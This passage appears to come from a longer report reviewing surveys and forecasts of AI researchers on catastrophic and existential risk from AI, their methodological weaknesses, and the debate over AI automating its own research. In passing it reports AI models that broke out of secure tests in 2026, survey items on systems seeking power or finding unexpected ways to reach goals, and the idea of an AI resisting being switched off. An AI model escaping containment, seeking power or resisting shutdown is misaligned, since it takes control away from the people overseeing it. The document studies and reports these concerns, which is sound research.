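Researchers were also concerned about harms other than extinction. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Most chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information (86%), the manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses (73%), rulers using AI to control their people (73%), and worsening inequality (71%).

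Only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Most (82.3%) thought it likely that at least some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. They were less convinced that any would "take actions to attain power", the only one of eleven traits for which the median answer was below an even chance. The argument about losing control of AI depends more on this trait than on any of the others.

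Grace and colleagues also presented respondents with Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those surveyed, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, which is close to McCarthy's position in 1973. Still, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

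On another question, 55% of the 671 people who answered said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. If those 671 were typical, at least an eighth of all respondents held this view and also gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more. The two views are compatible, because a researcher can think the public fears the wrong kinds of AI, or fears AI for the wrong reasons, and still be uneasy about it.

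Respondents were divided almost evenly over the pace of AI progress. When asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34.7% chose somewhat or much slower, 26.9% the current speed, and 38.4% somewhat or much faster. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not mean falling behind a rival.

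The fourth ESPAI had 1,580 respondents in 2024. AI Impacts published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, a title which suggests that expected dates kept moving closer. Respondents answered about two years before AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems, and before models broke out of secure tests, so even the latest ESPAI describes opinion from before the events that alarmed Christiano and others in the autumn of 2026.

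### One worry each

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, they instead asked authors of recent AI papers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

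Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says this share was about the same in universities and in industry, and calls the result a clear corrective to media hype.

This finding does correct any impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But the answers were split into 51 categories, so nearly every share is small. Bias had 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, which doesn't mean researchers are unconcerned about privacy. The team also counted several related fears separately: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%), and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of the categories. That is still a small minority, though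 about the same size as the group worried about malicious use. Some of that group may also have had a catastrophe in mind, such as a terrorist releasing an engineered virus.

Respondents' main worries differed according to whether they thought AGI was inevitable. About half (51%) agreed that it is, 24% disagreed, and the rest chose neither. The survey team did not define AGI. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of those who did not.

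Tech Brew (2025) reports that respondents who believed AGI is inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Among all respondents, about four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. This question differs slightly from the one Grace and colleagues asked, because someone content with the present pace would also reject "as quickly as possible".

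### Researchers and the public

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In the UCL survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public a similar question in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States, identified through AI conferences, and more than 5,000 other U.S. adults in the second half of 2024. The experts were more optimistic than the public. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The two groups had similar views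 on regulation, with 56% of experts and 58% of the public more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

A hopeful answer to Pew is weak evidence of what a respondent thinks about extinction. The typical ESPAI respondent, who thinks a good outcome is likely but puts the chance of disaster at 5%, could honestly tell Pew that AI will have a positive effect. Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) captured this mixture better by measuring views of risks and benefits separately. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and grouped them by their answers, as O'Donovan and colleagues describe. The largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 20.6% were simply positive, and only 9.5% were sceptical of AI.

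### Knowing the arguments

Many researchers have not studied the subject much. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Those who knew least about such concepts were also the least concerned.

Someone who puts the risk at 1% could still agree with Field's statement that researchers should be concerned about it, just as engineers should be concerned about bridges falling down. The same experts disagreed widely about whether the risks are overstated. Field found that opinions clustered around two pictures of AI, as a tool that people can control and as an agent that they can't. This split probably explains the experts' views better than the 78% agreement does, because someone who pictures a tool has no reason to ask whether it would resist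 being switched off.

Field takes the link between familiarity and concern as a reason to teach the basic concepts first. Similarly, ESPAI's 2023 respondents tended to give higher probabilities if they had thought more about AI risk. The arguments may persuade people who hear them, or worried people may look for arguments while people who find the idea silly stop reading early. Both are probably true to some extent. To separate the two effects, someone would have to explain the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and then compare the two halves.

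### Safety specialists and a panel on nearer risks

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 20% for the same outcome resulting from too little technical safety research. A poll of 59 AI safety leaders in February 2026 found a median P(doom) of 25%.

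These medians are four to six times ESPAI's usual 5%. The specialists have thought about the question longer than most conference authors, but many entered the field already worried, so their figures are not a good measure of what AI researchers in general think.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a panel study from late 2025 that covered many kinds of risk over a much shorter period. The study used the Delphi method: 272 experts from around the world rated the same 24 risks in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. They thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

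A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so these results are less alarming than they sound next to ESPAI's. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack and no deaths could have given a high answer. The drop from 18 risks to five is more useful, because it shows that these experts thought ordinary precautions would make a real difference within five years.

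This table lists the main results. "Extremely bad" refers to the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, and a dash means that no simple response rate is available for that study.

| Survey | When asked | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Mean 18% |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 | 21% | The same | Median 5% |
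| Bensinger | 2021 | 44 | 38% | Probability of a drastically worse future because AI did not do what its deployers intended | Median 30% |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 | 17% | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The same | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 1,321 of the 2,778 | 15% overall | Probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
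| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Pew | 2024 | 1,013 | – | AI's effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% positive |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | 10% | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 | 8% | Size of AI's risks and benefits | 40.9% saw both as high |
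| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 2025 | 272 | – | Probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |

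## Why surveys give such different pictures

People quote ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something equally bad as evidence that AI researchers are frightened. People also quote the UCL team's survey, where 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, as evidence that they aren't. Both figures could be accurate, because the two teams asked different questions.

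### Naming a worry and giving a probability

Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI-assisted fraud is certain and that extinction has a 5% chance. Their median probability of extinction is 5%. If someone asks for their greatest worry and they go by what is most likely, all of them will name fraud and 0% will name extinction. If they go by expected deaths, all of them will name extinction, because 5% of eight billion people is 400 million. So the share who name extinction is a poor measure of how likely they think it is.

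The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation nevertheless asked in a headline whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, and answered "Our survey suggests not". The same reasoning would imply that researchers aren't concerned about misinformation, since about 91% named something else. O'Donovan and colleagues also infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, although half of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable.

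ESPAI has a different weakness, because respondents who have never considered the subject will usually still give a number. The UCL question is better evidence of what researchers are thinking about, while ESPAI's is better evidence of how they judge extinction when asked about it.

### Tasks, occupations and years

ESPAI's forecasts of when machines will outperform people vary by decades depending on how the question is worded. Some respondents forecast when this would happen for all tasks, and others for all occupations. The table shows the year by which each combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, as Grace and colleagues report it.

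| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A surgeon's job is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do the job too. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was later. Each respondent was asked about only one of the two, so nobody had the chance to notice the conflict.

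Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap", but they mention some possible causes. People who got the occupations version first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than the phrase "every task" does. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only what was feasible.

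The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would do every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, so it depends partly on that choice of weighting.

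Changes over time are safer to interpret than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is good evidence that opinion shifted. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later, so the change in one was a poor guide to the change in the other.

### Percentages and odds

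The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed the format of a question about existential risk from AI, though it surveyed college graduates rather than AI researchers. Graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

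In AI Impacts' answers to critics, Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who write 5% mean a much smaller probability. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny probabilities too. People who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably seen other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

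These are good replies to the idea that respondents rounded badly, but they are less effective against the possibility that many people have no settled number and take a hint from the scale in front of them. The graduates' 5% was the same as the AI researchers' usual median, which could be a coincidence or could mean that people write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The experiment also changed both the examples and the format at once, and low examples may pull answers down just as percentages pull them up, so it doesn't show that 1 in 15 million was the graduates' real opinion. Randomly assigning AI researchers to one of the two versions would show how much of this applies to them.

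### One set of answers, several headlines

Even when everyone agrees on the question, a journalist has to choose how to summarise the answers. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15%. Four in ten see at least a 10% chance, and six in ten see less than that. All four statements are true, but a reader would probably find the median and the "six in ten" figure reassuring and the other two alarming.

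If the most worried researcher lowers their estimate from 90% to 40%, the mean falls from 15% to 10%, but the median and the share giving at least 10% stay the same. The mean can therefore fall from one survey to the next because of a few people at the extreme, even if the typical researcher's view hasn't changed.

### The researchers who did not reply

ESPAI's 15% response rate in 2023 is a share of only the 18,459 email addresses that worked. The UCL team's 7.6% is not quite comparable, because it corresponds to the 7,595 people who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

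*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows how to calculate the range of opinion shares consistent with a poll if we assume nothing about the people who didn't answer. Let *r* be the response rate and *p* the share of respondents with some opinion. The share among everyone invited is then between *pr*, if no non-responder holds the opinion, and *pr* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do.

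In ESPAI 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but only 15% of the people invited replied. Among everyone invited, the share who would give that answer could be anywhere from about 6% (0.38 × 0.15), if none of the nonrespondents would, to about 91% (0.06 + 0.85), if all of them would. The ordinary margin of error is about two percentage points because it covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink that margin, but if 15% replied again, the range would be just as wide.

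The true share is very unlikely to be near either end of the range, because non-responders almost certainly don't all hold the same view. Election pollsters get answers from as few as 1% or 2% of the people they call and still usually come within several points of the result. But they can check their methods against the votes, and no such check exists for opinions about extinction. If non-responders were half as likely as respondents to give a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 22%, well below the 38% among respondents.

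Grace's team tried to prevent this kind of bias and checked for signs of it. They paid respondents $50, sent at least four reminders, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started answering finished, so few people quit when extinction came up. The team also looked up public information on 369 responders and 589 non-responders. Compared with the average invitee, people in industry were 61% as likely to reply, women 66%, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69%. These groups mostly answered much like other respondents, though women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

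Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so campaigners who rushed to take part did not create that result. People who find the whole subject silly may still have biased the result in the other direction by deleting the email. Comparing citations and employers can't detect this either, because two professors with the same job and record may differ in whether they find the subject silly.

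A self-selected audience can give very different answers. In March 2026, people who had come to hear MIRI's president discuss the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard answered nearly the same extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer among 89 of them was in the 40–60% range before the talk. The organisers had also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and 40–60% was the middle of the seven options, a natural choice for anyone unsure.

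### Why Dietterich declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, is one of the few non-responders whose reasons are public. He told Scientific American that some questions made respondents assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and noted that nobody asked them to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

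Dietterich is right that the question on the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence was based on the assumption that such machines will exist. Someone who thinks they have an even chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of ending in disaster if they do, should put the overall risk from them at 2.5%. But the question about "future AI advances" causing extinction didn't include that assumption, and its median answer was also 5%. His complaint about the lack of analysis is harder to answer, since respondents spent only about 16 minutes on the whole survey.

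Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She says the results refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also argues that people can't avoid guessing about the future, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is already relying on a guess. Critics point out that groups worried about AI risk have funded her work. She answers that money for it has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that half the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

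Dietterich's refusal shows that people's opinions can affect whether they respond. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined to take part why they had done so, and two of the twelve who answered gave similar reasons, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention from "systemic problems". She thinks such people might make up a tenth of non-responders, but doubts there are that many. If they did make up a tenth, and none of them would have given a 10% chance of disaster, the 38% would fall only to about 35%. But twelve people are far too few to establish how common Dietterich's attitude is.

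Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, ignored her survey invitation because she gets too many such emails. She suspected that surveys attract more junior people, and the lower response rate among highly cited researchers suggests she was partly right. She also objected that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well have answered differently.

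### The poll of AAAI fellows

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Nick Bostrom's use of surveys and conducted his own. He asked fellows of AAAI when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, a rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". MIT Technology Review published his article under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Brown wrote in *A.I. Experts*, a report for the website Inverse, that the survey "suggests we have little to worry about".

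In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years", although he was concerned. He and Dafoe wrote that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore climate change.

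Researchers' predictions of when advanced AI will arrive don't show how dangerous they think it will be, and statistics about danger also need careful reading. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones. The same group gave the extremely bad outcome alone an average probability of 8%, and with 29 respondents, "more than half" could mean 15 people.

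Etzioni answered that all three of them wanted to assess the risk from data. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining disagreements. The fellows were right about the first ten years, since no superintelligence had appeared by the autumn of 2026.

### Four months of argument

If researchers disagree because they have heard different arguments, discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

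In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI specialist finished with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. The paper reports that after four months "neither side materially moved the other's views". Nothing that happened in those months could prove either side wrong about 2100, so participants could read every opposing argument and still reasonably trust their first judgment.

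One way to choose between the specialists and the superforecasters is to compare their accuracy on questions that have already been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI. The specialists had given an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Assuming that little will change usually works well for short-term political forecasts, but it works poorly for a technology that keeps improving.

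### A percentage that was not a probability

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks more than 300 experts new questions every month. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

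The experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Such a forecast can differ greatly from the probability that the scenario will happen. An expert who is certain of moderate progress, but expects 23% of colleagues to exaggerate it, would answer 23% for the rapid scenario. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone agrees on it might give the same answer. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its description to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

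The "slow" scenario was the slowest that respondents could choose, yet it included AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The institute asked only for the best match, so a sceptic could still choose "slow", but the label may have led respondents to see quite fast progress as the minimum to expect.

### Whether building AI teaches people to predict its effects

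The panel's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. One early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but few of the experts can have thought it likely so soon. The public did not foresee it any better, and predicted less progress than the experts on most of the panel's questions. Knowing about AI seems to help people predict what it will be able to do, though less than one might hope.

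Dafoe and Russell recount how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a warning against trusting the most eminent expert, but Szilard was a physicist too, and an outsider would probably not have had his idea.

Predicting whether AI will cause extinction takes more than technical knowledge. A forecaster has to judge whether people will build a superintelligence, what it will try to do, and whether companies and governments will stop it in time. AI researchers have an advantage on the first two questions, but the third depends as much on politics and business as on technology. Grace and colleagues say they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents.

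People usually become good at forecasting by finding out when they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) says that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that it has "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares his institute's work to surveys that have recorded economists' forecasts of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Economists can soon check their inflation forecasts against the actual figures, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

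Grace and Dietterich disagree less than their dispute suggests. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks it would often be better to respond with more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. He wants funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit.

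## Disagreement over whether AI will speed up its own development

On one question, whether AI will speed up its own development, researchers have begun to attempt the kind of careful analysis that Dietterich wanted.

AI companies employ people to find better ways of building AI. If AI systems did this work, each improvement would make them better researchers or let a company run more of them on the same computers, so the next improvement might come sooner. In his 1965 argument, I. J. Good assumed that these gains would not shrink. Gains from research usually do shrink, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. AI progress will therefore speed up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

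### The number that decides the outcome

Economists compare the two effects with a number called *r*, which is how many times AI capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Capability here means how much research the same computers can do.

For capability to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, it works twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

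Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 2, the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the work. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

If *r* stayed at 2, an infinite number of doublings would happen within about 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point, and the practical question is how capable AI would be by then.

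Rising research costs don't rule out an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often argue that they do. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes that they refute the idea, because yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to level off. Rising costs are also compatible with acceleration under the formula, because even when *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last. The spending figures better support a weaker claim, that progress up to 2025 still depended mainly on increased spending.

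### What the estimates leave out

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected published estimates of *r* and added a new one, based mainly on how fast AI models are becoming cheaper to run. The last column of this table shows the formula's result for each central estimate, again assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

| What researchers measured | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Second doubling |
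| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13.8 months |
| Efficiency of AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 11.5 months |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 10.7 months |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 10.4 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 8.7 months |

Four of the five ranges include values above and below 1, so the data are consistent with either outcome. Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 from the evidence on software research. They also note that the median AI researcher surveyed gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

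These estimates may be too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed number of computers. They come from years when companies were also buying far more computing power, and some methods help much more on large computers than on small ones. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older kinds of model and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If the loop produced only gains of that kind, *r* would be about 0.1 and progress would stall almost immediately. That is probably too pessimistic, since methods that need large computers would still work on the very large ones companies already own.

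The simple model also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did only some of it, the tasks left to people would slow down the rest. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough, which looks easier to meet than the first. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that people still do. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

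Neither version includes the computing power and time that experiments take. An AI system might think of a hundred new training methods in an afternoon, but testing one properly can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Additional AI researchers would have to share the same limited computing power, although better researchers would waste less of it on unhelpful experiments. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's work, a problem that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "stepping on toes".

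Some omissions make the models underestimate how much AI could speed up its own development. AI might become better than any person at choosing which experiments to run, but Tadepalli's model counts this only as greater efficiency on a task AI already does. AI might also design better chips, though factories would still take time to make them.

### What 25 researchers expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers whether they expected AI to automate AI research, and what would follow. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops and the rest through personal contacts. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

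Most of the researchers interviewed already worked on related subjects, which helps explain why 20 of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster research would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that laws and human understanding would fall behind.

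Participants who believed in the risk did not necessarily expect explosive growth. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path in which AI would get very good at programming, then at running experiments, then at research as a whole. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One former researcher at a company said staff there were confident because they had seen earlier objections that "just turned out to be false". That experience deserves weight, since academics mostly had not seen the same systems, but it doesn't show that the remaining objections are wrong.

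The academics' best objection came from a doctoral student, who argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will transform the field, so it is hard to train a machine to do so. In 15 interviews, participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the difficult part would be picking out the good ideas.

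Participants also named milestones that would change their minds. A professor in China suggested AI writing 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. By 2026, AI had helped to translate a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. A doctoral student suggested a harder test, in which AI proposes a new way of training models and shows that it works on a large one. This test would be more informative because it would measure whether AI can come up with research ideas as well as carry them out.

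### Why academics avoided the subject, and what changed

Conitzer, a computer scientist who helped lead the safety chapter of AAAI's 2025 report, recalls that industry staff, academics and futurists formed separate groups at a 2017 meeting at Asilomar. A woman who sat down beside him immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He writes that academics avoided such talk because they had learned from the AI winters to value rigorous results over predictions.

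He thinks academics are still more cautious than others, but that AI can now do so much that little speculation is necessary. It has become very hard to find a specific task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Researchers used to find that methods worked worse in the real world than people had hoped, but more recently some have worked much better than anyone expected.

As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could, and it trained one from scratch without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, and some seemed to work. The new model was still very poor, partly because he had so little computing power. He acknowledges that this small experiment mostly shows that AI can carry out the steps of building a model, and that it remains unclear whether AI could design a successor significantly better than itself.

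In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members found that they meant different things by the term. If it includes cases where people still do some of the steps, it seems to be happening already. They also imagined very different results. The process might fizzle out, or produce a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. It might lead to AI that runs factories and builds new ones, or to AI whose thinking people could not follow at all. Two researchers can therefore appear to disagree about recursive self-improvement when one is describing current practice and the other is denying that it will lead to a machine beyond human understanding.

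### What AI does inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it uses AI in its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model tries to speed up, as much as possible, a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, the company's model made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, a newer model made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

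That tests how well a model carries out a task somebody else has set. To test judgment, the company found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is evidence against the view that AI can't learn research judgment. It doesn't show that the model has better judgment than the researchers, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly, and another copy of Claude decided who was right.

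According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The company took about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

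The rise within six months is striking, even if an AI's ratings of its own role are somewhat generous. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI also helps with the rest, so the true gain could be larger. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

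This fits poorly with a poll from March, in which the median estimate among 130 research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. The company itself considered that too high. The difference may also arise partly because someone who writes four times as much code still has to wait for the same experiments. Outsiders can't easily check any of these numbers. The evaluation nonprofit METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic assessment of the risks from automated research and noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

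### The fall in pretraining loss

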